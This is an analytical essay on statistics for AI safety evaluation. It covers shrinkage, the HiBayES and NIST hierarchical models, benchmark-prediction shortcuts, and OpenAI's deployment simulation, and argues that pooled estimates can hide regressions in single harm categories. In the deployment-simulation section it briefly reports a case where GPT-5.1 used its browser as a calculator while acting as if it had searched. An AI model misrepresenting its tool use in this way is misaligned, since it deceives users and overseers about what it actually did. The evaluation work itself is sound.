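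Ash and colleagues were more cautious about using the number of patients treated for a condition to set the target, and neither endorsed nor rejected it. They had three concerns. First, some small hospitals perform well, and a target based on size alone would be unfair to them. Second, a hospital may have few patients because its poor results drove them away, which would make volume partly a result of quality. They thought that using volume from earlier years would probably avoid this problem. Third, small hospitals may look worse because the model does not fully account for how ill their patients are.

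The disagreement was partly about the purpose of the ratings. CMS had asked the committee how to compare each hospital's results with those expected nationally for the same kinds of patients. George and colleagues wanted to help patients choose a hospital. Patients making that choice benefit from knowing that small hospitals are riskier on average, even if nobody can tell which ones are exceptions.

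The white paper also acknowledged a weakness of Medicare's kind of model, citing unpublished work by Wolfe and Kalbfleisch. They found that shrinking estimates toward one average gave a lower error on average but a higher error for centres with exceptional performance. Separate estimates for each centre also had substantially more power to identify those centres. Regulators looking for dangerous hospitals need to find such exceptions, as do developers checking whether one harm category has got much worse.

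### A target that depends on hospital volume

In their simplest alternative to Medicare's model, George and colleagues changed only the average hospital effect, making it a linear function of the logarithm of volume. The model therefore shrank each hospital's estimate toward the level typical of hospitals with similar volume. The slope was estimated from the data and could have been zero, but it came out at −0.106, with a 95% interval from −0.116 to −0.096. For the same patient, the model would shrink a hospital with 23 cases in three years toward odds of death about 37% higher than for a hospital with 467 cases. If the larger hospital's target death rate was 15%, the smaller one's would be 19.5%.

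The fullest model also included the numbers of nurses and trainee doctors per bed, whether the hospital could perform certain heart procedures, and an interaction between volume and the patient's age. It classified 906 of the 1,116 hospitals in the lowest-volume quarter as having high mortality. Most of these hospitals had too few patients for their own results to show this, so the model rated them largely on the record of similar hospitals.

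The new target therefore creates the unfairness that Ash and colleagues warned about. George and colleagues acknowledged that a good small hospital may be unable to overcome the poor results of its peers. They suggested publishing the uncertainty around each rate and looking for characteristics that distinguish the better small hospitals. *Improving The Accuracy Of Hospital Quality Ratings* (2020), published ten years after Silber and colleagues' study, still called the model's underestimate of deaths at small hospitals striking.

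Medicare's method of converting estimates into published rates also set too lenient a benchmark. It compared a hospital's predicted deaths with those expected if the same patients had gone to an average hospital, and it counted every hospital equally in that average, even though most patients go to large hospitals, which are safer. When George and colleagues applied this method to their improved models, the resulting rates still understated mortality. They recommended instead estimating what each hospital's death rate would be if it treated every patient in the country.

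A developer could not easily copy the volume-based target, because a system card may have only 15 or 20 scores, while Medicare had more than 4,000 hospitals from which to learn how size relates to mortality. But it could easily check its statistical model on new data, by adding up the failures the model predicts for the smallest categories and comparing the total with the failures observed in a fresh set of prompts. If the predicted total were far too low, that would show that the model was pulling those categories toward the wrong target.

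### What shrinkage does well

Drug trials have the same difficulty with small groups of patients and provide some of the best evidence for shrinkage. In *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation*, Wolbers, Pedrera Gómez and colleagues (2026) compared several forms of shrinkage with separate estimates for each subgroup. Across their simulations, shrinkage reduced the overall typical error by 8% to 43%.

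One simulated scenario had 1,000 trials, each with 1,000 patients and 25 overlapping subgroups. The drug worked overall but had no effect in one subgroup, which contained 30% of the patients. The separate estimates correctly ranked that subgroup worst in 51% of the trials, and the shrunken estimates did so in 63% to 67%. Small subgroups often have extreme raw results by chance. Shrinkage moves these results furthest toward the average, so small subgroups are less likely to rank worse than the one where the drug had no effect.

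Although shrinkage was better at finding the worst subgroup, it made the estimate of the drug's effect there less accurate. The typical error rose from 0.20 to between 0.22 and 0.31 on a logarithmic scale. The drug had no benefit in that subgroup, but on average it appeared to reduce the risk of disease progression or death by roughly 9% to 21%. The 95% intervals contained the true value in only 73% to 93% of trials.

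When applied to data from the GALLIUM trial, shrinkage turned an estimated harm into an estimated benefit. The trial compared two drug combinations in 1,202 patients with follicular lymphoma, a blood cancer. The new combination reduced the risk of progression or death by 34% overall, but the raw estimate for the lowest-risk patients was a 17% increase. That group had only 40 cases of progression or death, and the raw interval ran from a 37% reduction to more than a doubling. The methods in *Using shrinkage methods to estimate treatment effects in overlapping subgroups* (Wolbers, Vázquez Rabuñal and colleagues, 2024) changed the estimate to a reduction of between 11% and 32%, depending on their settings. The paper notes that there had been no medical reason to expect a different effect in these patients. Shrinkage may well have corrected a chance result here, but if the harm had been real,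 shrinkage would have concealed it.

Shrinkage also reduces false alarms. If the average change is zero, a shrunken 95% interval excludes zero only when the raw change exceeds 1.96/√w standard errors. With a weight w of 0.5, this threshold is 2.77, almost the same as the Bonferroni threshold of 2.81 for ten comparisons. The chance of at least one false alarm across ten unchanged categories falls from 40% to about 5%.

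The drawback of shrinkage is lower power to detect real changes. Suppose self-harm really gets worse by four points and its standard error is 1.5. The raw test detects the change 76% of the time, but the shrunken interval detects it only 46% of the time. If the other categories improve by one point on average, the second figure drops to 22%, because their improvement pulls the self-harm estimate down. *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling* (Corani, Benavoli and colleagues, 2016) describes a similar trade-off for programs that sort data into classes. Its hierarchical model estimated the differences between two programs more accurately, but its test was more conservative and tended to miss more real differences.

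### When shrinkage harms a group, and how to limit it

Shrinkage makes a group's estimate worse when the group's true value lies far from the target relative to its standard error. With the weight derived above, its expected squared error exceeds that of the raw estimate if the distance from the target is greater than

√(s² + 2τ²)

When the spread between groups is small, this limit is little more than one standard error. In the self-harm example, the limits are 3.7, 2.6 and 2.3 points for standard errors of 3, 1.5 and 1. If self-harm truly worsened by four points, it lies five points from the average, beyond all three limits. Shrinkage then raises its typical error from 3 to 4.0 points, from 1.5 to 2.6 and from 1 to 1.7, respectively.

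The formula allows this harm because it assumes such categories are very rare. If true changes follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, fewer than one category in a thousand will be at least five points from the average. But a training change that affects only conversations about self-harm could easily cause a difference that large, and the modest changes in other categories would be little help in estimating how likely that is.

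Efron and Morris developed a compromise called the limited translation estimator, which shrinks estimates as usual but never moves one by more than a chosen distance, such as one standard error. For Clemente, one standard error was about .066, so the limited estimate is .334 instead of .290, much closer to the .346 he went on to hit. In the self-harm example, the three estimates become +1.0, +2.5 and +3.0 points instead of 0.0, +1.5 and +2.5.

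With this limit, no group's expected squared error can be more than twice that of its raw estimate, however far the group lies from the target. When the normal distribution is right, the limit still keeps 88%, 94% and 98% of the reduction in average squared error for standard errors of 3, 1.5 and 1 point, respectively. It can't make up for too little data, though. With 200 prompts, the self-harm estimate would still be only +1.0, with a wide margin of error.

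Another option is to replace the normal distribution with one that allows for occasional outliers. Wolbers and colleagues used a horseshoe prior, which assumes at the start that most differences are close to zero but a few may be large. It shrinks small differences strongly and large ones much less, if the data support them. In the scenario with the failing subgroup, it identified that subgroup 65% of the time, compared with 62% for a normal distribution in the same model. Even so, its intervals contained the subgroup's true value in at most 81% of trials. Wolbers and colleagues recommend showing shrunken estimates alongside the raw ones. In the self-harm example, a reader would then see both the 0.0 and the +4.0.

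## Hierarchical models in government AI evaluation

Government evaluators now recommend analyzing AI tests with hierarchical models, the kind of statistical model that Medicare used for hospitals. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced AI systems, released a framework called HiBayES. NIST followed in February 2026 with a technical report on a closely related method. Both methods extract more information from scarce data than separate averages can. Whether they would reveal a regression in a single harm category depends largely on an assumption about how much the categories are likely to differ.

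### The structure of HiBayES

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) accounts for the nested structure of evaluation data by estimating all its levels together. A model attempts each question several times, the questions belong to a subdomain, such as one coding benchmark, and the subdomains belong to a domain, such as coding. Evaluators often average over some of these levels before comparing models, which discards information about where the variation comes from.

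Evaluators use hierarchical models partly to reduce costs. A single task for an AI agent can use hundreds of dollars' worth of computing, so evaluators may have very few results. Luettgau and colleagues say that HiBayES remains reliable with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation, because a low score on one reasoning benchmark also informs the estimate for another. The UK AI Security Institute's *HiBayES* summary presents this as a way to reduce the data, and potentially the money, that an evaluation needs.

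In its simplest form, the model has three lines. For domain j, with n questions and a true pass rate p,

passes in domain j ~ Binomial(nⱼ, pⱼ)

log-odds of pⱼ = θⱼ

θⱼ ~ Normal(μ, τ)

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), a scale on which rates near 0% and 100% are easier to model. The third line treats the domains as draws from one bell curve with mean μ and spread τ, which produces shrinkage. Because the model is Bayesian, the analyst must also give each unknown a prior, a distribution of the values considered plausible before seeing the data. The prior on τ matters most here, since a small spread means strong shrinkage.

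### A worked example with 8,025 questions

The first example in the paper applies this model to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. The estimated pass rates are 0.47 for coding (95% interval 0.44 to 0.49) and 0.84 for reasoning (95% interval 0.83 to 0.85). Both estimates are close to the raw scores.

HiBayES places the overall score midway between the two domains. A plain average over all the questions would be about 0.78, because 84% of them test reasoning. The midway score is an advantage for safety testing, where a large category with good results could otherwise dominate the total.

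Luettgau and colleagues also argue that conventional error bars are too narrow, but they compare their own 95% intervals with error bars of one standard error, which should be only about half as wide. An ordinary 95% interval would run from 0.44 to 0.50 for coding and from 0.83 to 0.85 for reasoning, so with this much data the two approaches agree almost exactly.

The prior on the spread between domains in this example is HalfNormal(0.1), the right-hand half of a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1. It puts 95% of the probability on spreads below 0.2. But coding and reasoning each lie about 0.89 from their midpoint on the log-odds scale, nearly nine times the prior's standard deviation of 0.1. If the spread had been fixed at 0.1, the coding estimate would have moved from 0.47 to about 0.53. The estimate didn't move this way because thousands of answers outweighed the prior.

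### The same prior with 20 prompts

A harm category may have only a few dozen prompts. Suppose, as an illustration rather than a result from the paper, that a model passes 14 of 20 prompts in one domain (70%), the average across domains is 90%, and the spread is known to be 0.1.

The squared standard error of a pass rate on the log-odds scale is about 1/[np(1 − p)]. Here that is 1/(20 × 0.7 × 0.3) = 0.238. The squared spread is 0.1² = 0.01. The weight formula from the hospital example then gives the share of its own deviation that the domain keeps:

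w = 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.238) = 0.04

The domain's pass rate of 70% has log-odds of 0.85, which is 1.35 below the 2.20 for the average of 90%. The estimate keeps 4% of that distance, or 0.05, so it is 2.14, which converts back to a pass rate of 89.5%. The estimated failure rate is therefore 10.5%, although the model failed on 30% of the prompts.

| Spread between domains | Weight with 20 prompts | Weight with 200 | Weight with 2,000 | Estimate after 14 passes in 20 |
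|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4% | 30% | 81% | 89.5% |
| 0.5 | 51% | 91% | 99% | 82% |
| 1.0 | 81% | 98% | 99.8% | 75% |

A complete HiBayES analysis would estimate the spread instead of fixing it, but 20 prompts could change it only slightly. The HalfNormal(0.1) prior makes a spread of 0.5 about 160,000 times less plausible than a spread of 0.1, while 14 passes in 20 favour the larger spread by a factor of less than three. Luettgau and colleagues recommend priors weak enough to be overridden by data, and advise analysts to check what a prior implies before fitting the model. This prior would fail such a check for most safety tests, because with an average failure rate of 2%, a spread of 0.1 implies that the typical harm category has a failure rate between 1.8% and 2.2%.

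Failure rates that low also make the shrinkage stronger, because rare failures provide little information. If the average is 2% and the spread is 0.1, the self-harm category from the first section's example, with 12 failures in 200 prompts, keeps about 10% of its deviation from the average, and its estimated failure rate drops from 6% to 2.2%. At that spread, a category with a 2% failure rate would need about 5,100 prompts to keep half of its deviation.

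If the AI model failed on all 20 prompts, a fixed spread of 0.1 would still produce an estimated pass rate of 88%. A hierarchical model that estimates the spread would arrive at a much larger one in such an extreme case, so the prior would have much less influence on the result. Shrinkage of this kind is therefore most likely to hide moderate regressions, which testers are also least likely to notice by reading the responses.

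### What the other two examples test

The second example compares Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o on four benchmarks, the smallest with 257 questions, and reaches much the same conclusions as ordinary significance tests. The statistical model centers each system's domains on that system's own average and applies the HalfNormal(0.1) prior at every level. In a safety comparison built this way, a new version's self-harm score would move toward that version's average in other categories rather than toward earlier models' self-harm scores. As with small hospitals, shrinking toward the wrong target can matter more than the amount of shrinkage.

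The third example is meant to show what HiBayES can do with little data. Four models attempted GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for AI agents, with about ten attempts at each task. That is little data per task, but the full dataset contains 11,650 observations. None of the three examples tests a whole domain with only about 20 results, which is when the prior would have the most influence.

On most GAIA tasks, a model either passed every attempt or failed every one. Luettgau and colleagues therefore gave each task its own success rate, which fitted the data better than a single rate for all tasks of the same kind. Safety testers have the same problem when they collect several responses to each prompt. Giving each prompt its own rate accounts for the correlation between responses to the same prompt, so testers don't need to calculate the effective sample size separately.

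### When two models count as equivalent

HiBayES also includes a rule for comparing two models by their 95% intervals. Under this rule, the models perform differently if the intervals do not overlap, the result is inconclusive if they overlap in part, and the models are equivalent if the narrower interval lies wholly inside the wider one. Luettgau and colleagues regard the ability to find equivalence as a great advantage over significance tests, which can't provide evidence that two models are the same.

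But a small sample produces a wide interval, which can easily contain a narrow one. The table compares the Wilson interval for an old version, which failed on 40 of 2,000 prompts, with the intervals for two possible results from a new version.

| Result for the new version | Failure rate | New version's interval | Old version's interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 failure in 20 | 5.0% | 0.9% to 23.6% | 1.5% to 2.7% | Equivalent |
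| 42 failures in 2,000 | 2.1% | 1.6% to 2.8% | 1.5% to 2.7% | Inconclusive |

Under the rule, the new version counts as equivalent in the first case, even though its failure rate could be more than ten times the old one. The second case has a hundred times as many prompts and almost identical results, but the outcome is inconclusive, so a developer could get a verdict of equivalence by testing less.

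The rule would often give this false reassurance. With 20 prompts, it counts the new version as equivalent if that version fails at most once. A version whose true failure rate had tripled to 6% would pass 66% of the time, and one whose rate had risen fivefold to 10% would pass 39% of the time. Showing equivalence requires an interval for the difference in failure rates that lies within a stated margin, as in a non-inferiority test.

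The rule for declaring a difference is strict, because two intervals of equal width stop overlapping only when the estimates differ by 2.77 standard errors of the difference, instead of the usual 1.96. Under this rule, detecting a rise from 2% to 4% would take about 1,900 prompts per model instead of 1,140. An analyst who already has a Bayesian model can avoid both problems by calculating the distribution of the difference directly.

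### NIST's two kinds of accuracy

NIST's report AI 800-3 distinguishes benchmark accuracy, a model's performance on the exact questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, its performance on all the questions that could have been in the test. The two estimates may be the same, but the estimate of generalized accuracy is less certain because the choice of questions adds error. A difference between two models can therefore be statistically significant for benchmark accuracy but not for generalized accuracy.

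OpenAI's extremism test shows how much the two can differ. The test probably had 53 prompts, and the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant failed on 5.7% of them. The table gives the standard error of the failure rate, assuming that repeated responses to one prompt have a correlation of 0.5.

| Responses per prompt | Error for these 53 prompts | Error for all such prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 points | 3.2 points |
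| 10 | 0.7 points | 2.4 points |

With enough responses, OpenAI could establish that a new version was worse on those 53 prompts but still know little about extremism prompts in general. The result on those prompts would be useful for a release decision anyway, because if a model has become more willing to answer even a few dangerous requests, OpenAI has reason to look for others.

NIST recommends estimating generalized accuracy with generalized linear mixed models, which are standard in other sciences but rare in AI evaluation. NIST's version treats question difficulties as random effects, meaning draws from a common distribution. *New Report*, NIST's announcement of AI 800-3, describes an evaluation of 22 leading models on GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) and Global-MMLU Lite (general knowledge in several languages). The mixed model gave scores similar to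 simple averages but narrower intervals for generalized accuracy.

The narrower intervals from hierarchical models depend on extra assumptions about the questions. NIST says the models offer some ways to check these assumptions, and that the checks can also expose faults in a test. Red-team sets would need such checks because modern AI models refuse most harmful prompts every time and fail repeatedly on a few. A bell curve may be a poor description of how difficulty varies across those prompts, as the all-or-nothing results on GAIA suggest.

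This use of pooling combines questions to measure an AI model's overall level. Unlike the domain model in HiBayES, it does not by itself pull the estimate for one harm category toward the others. To find a regression in one category, an analyst would still have to add categories to the statistical model and decide how strongly to shrink their estimates.

The mixed model can also separate two sources of variation that an average combines. Some of the tested models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about small tables and one about whether arguments are logically valid. Their performance varied more from question to question on the table problems, while on the logic problems they were less consistent when they repeated the same question. In a safety test, the first pattern would point to particular prompts that a developer could investigate, and the second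 to a risk that the model might sometimes fail on any such prompt.

### Stability and sensitivity

A 2026 paper, *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, supports using hierarchical models for small datasets. It compared four ways of measuring uncertainty on question-and-answer benchmarks and an agent benchmark: ordinary confidence intervals, a bootstrap that resamples single items, a bootstrap that resamples whole groups of related items, and hierarchical Bayesian models. Methods that ignored the grouping of the data gave biased estimates, which could create false differences between models. The group bootstrap avoided this problem, but its estimates shifted substantially with the amount of data. The hierarchical models were the most stable on the agent benchmark, where their estimates of the effect of extra reasoning were four times less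 sensitive to the amount of data.

Stability is useful when estimating a general effect, such as whether extra reasoning helps. But it is a poor measure of how well a method detects regressions, because an estimate that doesn't depend on the data is also stable. Suppose the domain in the earlier illustration has a true pass rate of 70%. The raw estimate from 20 prompts would typically be off by about 10 percentage points. The shrunken estimate, with a spread of 0.1, would vary by only about 0.2 points between samples, but it would be almost 20 points too high every time.

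A fairer test for this purpose would plant a known regression in one category, then count how often each method detected it and how often each raised a false alarm. The drug-trial simulations were similar, and showed that shrinkage can help identify the worst group while understating how bad it is. The 2026 comparison measured bias and stability instead. Its results are a good reason to account for how the data are grouped, but only weak evidence that a shrunken estimate is reliable for an unusual category.

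### Remedies for too much shrinkage

The simplest remedy is a wider prior on the spread between groups. HiBayES's *Statistical Models* offers exponential priors for cases where the HalfNormal ones are "too informative", and one of its sample programs uses an exponential prior with a mean of 1 and a median of 0.69. With a spread of 0.69, a domain with 14 passes in 20 would keep 67% of its deviation instead of 4%. Users can also run several models side by side, including one with no hierarchy, or write their own. The package is still in development, and HiBayES's *Getting Started* warns users to expect bugs.

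A wide prior on the overall mean frees that mean from the analyst's initial guess, but the formulas that Fairall and Glinnan derive show that the group estimates still move toward one another. Only a larger assumed spread, or a lower pooling strength, weakens this effect. Fairall and Glinnan recommend publishing results for a range of pooling strengths instead of one. In the last column of the table with three spreads, for example, an estimated pass rate changes from 89.5% to 75% depending on the assumed spread, which shows readers that 20 prompts are too few to determine the rate.

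Wider priors weaken the shrinkage for every group, including those whose unusual results are only noise. Cancer researchers have a more selective method for basket trials, which test one drug on several types of cancer, each called a basket. Ordinary hierarchical models carry a "high risk of over shrinkage" when the baskets are not alike, according to *Mixture of Finite Mixtures Model for Basket Trial* (2020). *How to Add Baskets to an Ongoing Basket Trial with Information Borrowing* (2024) describes one remedy, a model called EXNEX. Each basket has some probability of belonging to the common distribution, and otherwise the model analyses it independently. The data update that probability.

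This can make a large difference for the domain with 14 passes in 20. If the analyst gives the domain an even chance of standing apart, in which case its log-odds could differ from the average by a standard deviation of 1, the result raises that chance to about 80% and lowers the estimated pass rate from 89.5% to roughly 78%. The method's weakness is that researchers must choose the starting probability before the trial, often with little or no information. If they started from 10%, the same data would raise the chance only to about one third. A heavy-tailed distribution, such as the horseshoe prior from the drug trials, allows for exceptions more smoothly.

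The charts in the HiBayES paper already show raw estimates beside the shrunken ones, as Wolbers and colleagues recommend. Outsiders can use the raw estimates to apply a different prior, as long as the developer gives the number of prompts.

For a decision, a more useful figure than either estimate is the probability that a regression exceeds a stated size. Clinical researchers have used such rules for decades. *Hierarchical Bayesian Model for Binary Responses* reproduces a 2003 example by Thall and colleagues, who considered a drug worth further study in a disease subtype if

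Pr(pᵢ > θ | data) > q

Here pᵢ is the subtype's true response rate, θ is the lowest useful rate (30% in the example) and q is the required certainty. The ten subtypes had very few patients, with results such as three responses in seven patients. A safety evaluator could instead calculate the probability that the new version's failure rate exceeds the old one's by more than a chosen margin. For OpenAI's extremism test, the Bayesian method described earlier gives a probability of about 40% that the failure rate rose by more than five percentage points, and about 12% that it rose by more than ten.

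This probability is only as reliable as the model used to calculate it. For the domain with 14 passes in 20, changing the spread from 0.1 to 1 raises the probability that the true pass rate is below 85% from about one in 100,000 to about 90%, even though the number of failures is the same.

The effect of shrinkage also depends on the burden of proof. *From Unsupervised Subgroups to Hypothetical State-Intervention Policies* (2026), a study of health data, uses a hierarchical "safety gate" that allows a treatment policy to act on a subgroup only if a large enough benefit is sufficiently probable. Shrinkage makes this gate harder to pass for a small group with a lucky result, because it lowers the group's estimated benefit. But if a rule blocks a release only when a regression is highly probable, shrinkage makes release more likely. A developer who wants shrinkage to make release decisions more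 cautious must require a high probability that no category has worsened by more than the margin, and must use a prior under which a large regression is possible.

### Predicting a new model's score from older ones

HiBayES mainly shares information between groups of questions. Other methods, also meant to save money, share it between models, using older models' results to predict how a new one would do on questions it has never answered. *tinyBenchmarks* (Polo, Weber and colleagues, 2024) showed that 100 selected questions were enough to estimate a model's score on MMLU, a 14,000-question test, to within about two percentage points on average.

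Their method adapts item response theory, which examiners use to score standardised tests. It estimates each question's difficulty, and the abilities the question requires, from the results of older models. It then estimates the new model's abilities from its answers to the 100 questions. The probability that model l answers question i correctly is

p = 1 / [1 + exp(−αᵢ·θₗ + βᵢ)]

where θₗ describes the model's abilities, αᵢ the abilities that the question requires and βᵢ its difficulty. In the basic version, the estimated score combines the observed answers with predictions for all the other questions. With 100 questions out of 14,000, more than 99% of the answers behind the score are predictions.

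This can work well for estimating a model's average ability. A safety regression is harder to predict because it departs from the pattern set by older models. A developer might have a red-team set with ten categories of 200 prompts and test a model on ten prompts from each. If the failure rate for self-harm has tripled from 2% to 6%, there is a 54% chance that all ten self-harm prompts will produce safe responses. The method would then predict the other 190 results using data from models that did not have the regression. Polo and colleagues warn that selecting questions by grouping them can be unreliable for a model that specialises in one domain, and that patterns of correct answers can change over time.

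Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, tested how much such methods depend on similarity between old and new models. They compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, with full results for at least 84 models on each. Every new model answered only 50 questions. In one experiment, they split the models into old and new at random. In the other, the weakest half were the old models and the top 30% were the new ones, which is closer to what happens when a developer releases a better model. The table gives the average error in percentage points for four of the methods.

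| Method, with 50 questions | Old and new models alike | New models better than old ones |
|---|---|---|
| Average of random questions | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Regression fitted to older models | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Item response method from *tinyBenchmarks* | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| AIPW, which corrects its predictions | 3.3 | 4.0 |

Compared with a simple average, regression on older results reduced the error by more than a third among similar models but nearly tripled it for better models. Even with 200 questions, the regression was off by 11.1 points, while the simple average was off by only 2.0. The item response method did much better than the regression on these models but no longer beat the simple average. Almost every method except the simple average had larger errors for models that answered less like the old ones.

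Successive versions of one product are often similar, which should favour these methods. But similarity across a whole test does not guarantee similarity in one harm category. Zhang and colleagues' result for better models is a reason for caution when a model improves overall but gets worse in one area, though they did not study that case.

More recent methods need even less data from the new model. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) predicts scores from stored responses of earlier models, even if those models answered different prompts, and tests this with as few as one to eight questions per task. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) predicts missing scores on 133 benchmarks and uses disagreement between predictors as one sign that a prediction is unreliable. However, predictors trained on data from the same older models could agree and still miss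 a new fault.

Augmented inverse propensity weighting (AIPW) was the only method that still beat the simple average for better models, which it did on 18 of the 19 benchmarks. It predicts the new model's result on every question, then uses the 50 real answers to correct the predictions. Poor predictions make the estimate less precise, but the correction keeps it centred on the true score. A developer could apply AIPW to a single harm category by using the old version's results as predictions, then testing the new version on a random sample of prompts to correct them.

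The gain would be modest. If the predictions have a correlation of 0.5 with the real results, AIPW removes at most about a quarter of the variance, as much as adding about a third more prompts would. Zhang and colleagues conclude that doubling the number of random questions beats all the other methods, even among similar models. Their averages support this for better models, where the error was 3.1 points with 100 random questions and 4.0 with AIPW on 50. Among similar models, however, the best method had an error of 2.7 points with 50 questions, compared with 3.3 for 100 random ones.

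## Estimating rare failures before release

Tests on difficult prompts do not show how often a new model will fail in ordinary use, and small test sets usually miss rare failures. Developers can instead replay many old conversations with the new model, or use a statistical model to extrapolate from a small test. Either way, they have to make assumptions about responses they have not observed.

### How deployment simulation works

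*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, describes deployment simulation, which gives a new model real conversations that users had with an older one. The researchers draw a uniform random sample of user messages from past ChatGPT conversations, after removing identifying information. They cut each conversation off after the sampled message, and the new model writes the next reply. A grader, GPT-5 Thinking, then checks the reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as disallowed sexual content or lying about the use of tools. The share of replies flagged for each kind is the forecast of its rate after release. Once the model is released, the researchers grade real conversations with it in the same way and compare the rates.

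An automated audit also looks for misbehaviour that has no category yet. In 700,000 conversations, a behaviour that occurs once in 35,000 replies should appear about 20 times, and the chance that it appears fewer than ten times is 0.5%. The audit is assumed to catch anything that appears at least ten times. The evidence for this assumption is one retrospective case, in which the audit caught a habit that emerged in GPT-5.1. The model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search.

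### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues tested the method on the releases of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They used about 200,000 conversations from each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and about 700,000 from GPT-5.4. They made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively. For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts before the release and revised them afterwards, but before looking at the production data.

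The nine categories and three releases gave 27 changes to predict. The simulation predicted the direction correctly for 20 of them, and OpenAI's fixed sets of challenging prompts did so for 16. For the 13 changes in which the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was right 12 times and the challenging prompts seven times.

The challenging prompts missed six large changes, three of them in extremism. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the rate of extremist content in real use rose from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000 replies. Yet neither model failed any of the extremism prompts, which probably numbered about 53, judging by OpenAI's later scores. A change in what users asked for may explain part of the rise, but a perfect score on a small test did not rule out a nearly sixfold increase in production. The simulation did predict an increase, from 0.8 to 1.3. Those rates amount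 to only a few flagged replies in 200,000 conversations, so the simulation may have been partly lucky to get the direction right.

The result for large changes is of limited use before a release, because nobody knows yet which changes will be large. Across all 20 categories for GPT-5.4, the simulation was no better overall than assuming no rate would change (p = 0.66). For emotional reliance, it forecast 10.6 violations per 100,000 replies, slightly below GPT-5.2's rate of 12.6, but the actual rate was 32.1. The worst error was for the calculator habit, which was 21 times as common as forecast.

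OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the true rate is 10 per 100,000, a forecast with that error would be 15 or 6.7. To find the cause of the errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer its own production conversations again. A perfect simulation would have reproduced the original rates. The mismatch between the simulated and original rates explained most of the largest errors, and without it the worst would have been about 2.5-fold. This is encouraging because OpenAI can improve its simulation more easily than it can predict what users will ask. But real rates also change without a new release, and in the typical category they varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models.

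Sexual content was a particular weakness. The simulation predicted the wrong direction in all three releases.

| Release | Forecast, per 100,000 replies | Real use, per 100,000 replies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 | 58.4 to 65.0 (up) | 69.4 to 53.0 (down) |
| GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 | 56.2 to 37.8 (down) | 53.0 to 88.7 (up) |
| GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | 100.3 to 92.1 (down) | 88.7 to 110.2 (up) |

### The forecast for GPT-5.6

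OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (26 June 2026) used the method to compare GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-5.5. It forecast about the same rate of violations on average, but a rise in disallowed sexual content from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies and a fall in disallowed mental health responses from 0.03% to 0.02%. OpenAI judged that the absolute rate of sexual content remained low and that the increase did not materially change the model's overall risk. The increase would mean 200 more violations per million replies, before any filters in the product.

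OpenAI simulated both models instead of comparing Sol's simulation with GPT-5.5's real record. Errors that affect both simulations equally cancel out in this comparison. For example, if the simulation missed half of each model's violations, the ratio of their violation rates would still be correct.

It tested each difference with Fisher's exact test at a significance level of 0.1, without correcting for the number of categories. With ten unchanged categories, this raises the chance of a false alarm from the earlier 40% to about 65%. A lenient threshold is still defensible for an early warning, and it reduces the sample needed. For a two-sided test at the 0.1 level, z₁ in the earlier formula is 1.645 instead of 1.96, so detecting the rise in sexual content with 80% power takes

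n = 6.18 × (0.0005 + 0.0007) / 0.0002² ≈ 185,000

conversations per model. The usual 0.05 level would require about 235,000. Fisher's test is somewhat stricter than this formula assumes, so the true requirement at the 0.1 level is closer to 195,000.

The card's text does not give the number of conversations, but for both results to be significant, OpenAI must have used roughly 90,000 or more per model. With 200,000, as in the earlier studies, it would have found about 100 sexual-content violations from GPT-5.5 and 140 from Sol, a difference with a p-value of about 0.01. Even 200,000 would be too few for the rarest categories, since detecting a doubling from one to two violations per 100,000 replies takes about 1.9 million conversations per model.

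The main doubt about the result is therefore the simulation's accuracy, rather than chance. The forecast increase is a factor of 1.4, while the simulated rates for GPT-5.5 typically differed from the real ones by a factor of 1.2. OpenAI had also changed the simulation too much to fairly check its previous forecast, which was for GPT-5.5. The improved version may have overcome the earlier trouble with sexual content, but the card contains no completed forecast that shows this.

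There was no similar warning in the fixed-prompt results. In July, OpenAI reported sexual content scores of 0.944 for GPT-5.5 and 0.948 for Sol, a difference of one prompt if the set had 268 prompts. With a set of that size, the chance of detecting a 40% rise in the failure rate would have been less than one in five. In August, OpenAI found a significant regression on sexual content, but that test used a different predecessor and the lowest reasoning setting. The mental health forecast agrees better with the July results, in which Sol scored 0.991 in simulated conversations and GPT-5.5 scored 0.820.

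### What a uniform sample leaves out

Like an online experiment, a uniform sample gives a realistic overall rate but contains very little data on unusual users. Suppose one message in 10,000 comes from someone deliberately seeking help with violence, and the old model helps 1% of the time while the new one helps 10% of the time. The overall violation rate rises from one to ten per million replies. In a sample of 200,000 replies from each model, the developer should expect 0.2 violations from the old model and two from the new one, so a tenfold regression would probably go unnoticed.

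OpenAI says the method can't measure behaviour that occurs less often than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million.

Williams and colleagues excluded temporary chats, business accounts, API traffic, conversations with attached files, and users who do not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models from their sample. The GPT-5.6 forecast also excluded conversations with images. People who intend to misuse a model may well prefer temporary chats or opt out of data use. If so, these exclusions would lower the measured rate of misuse.

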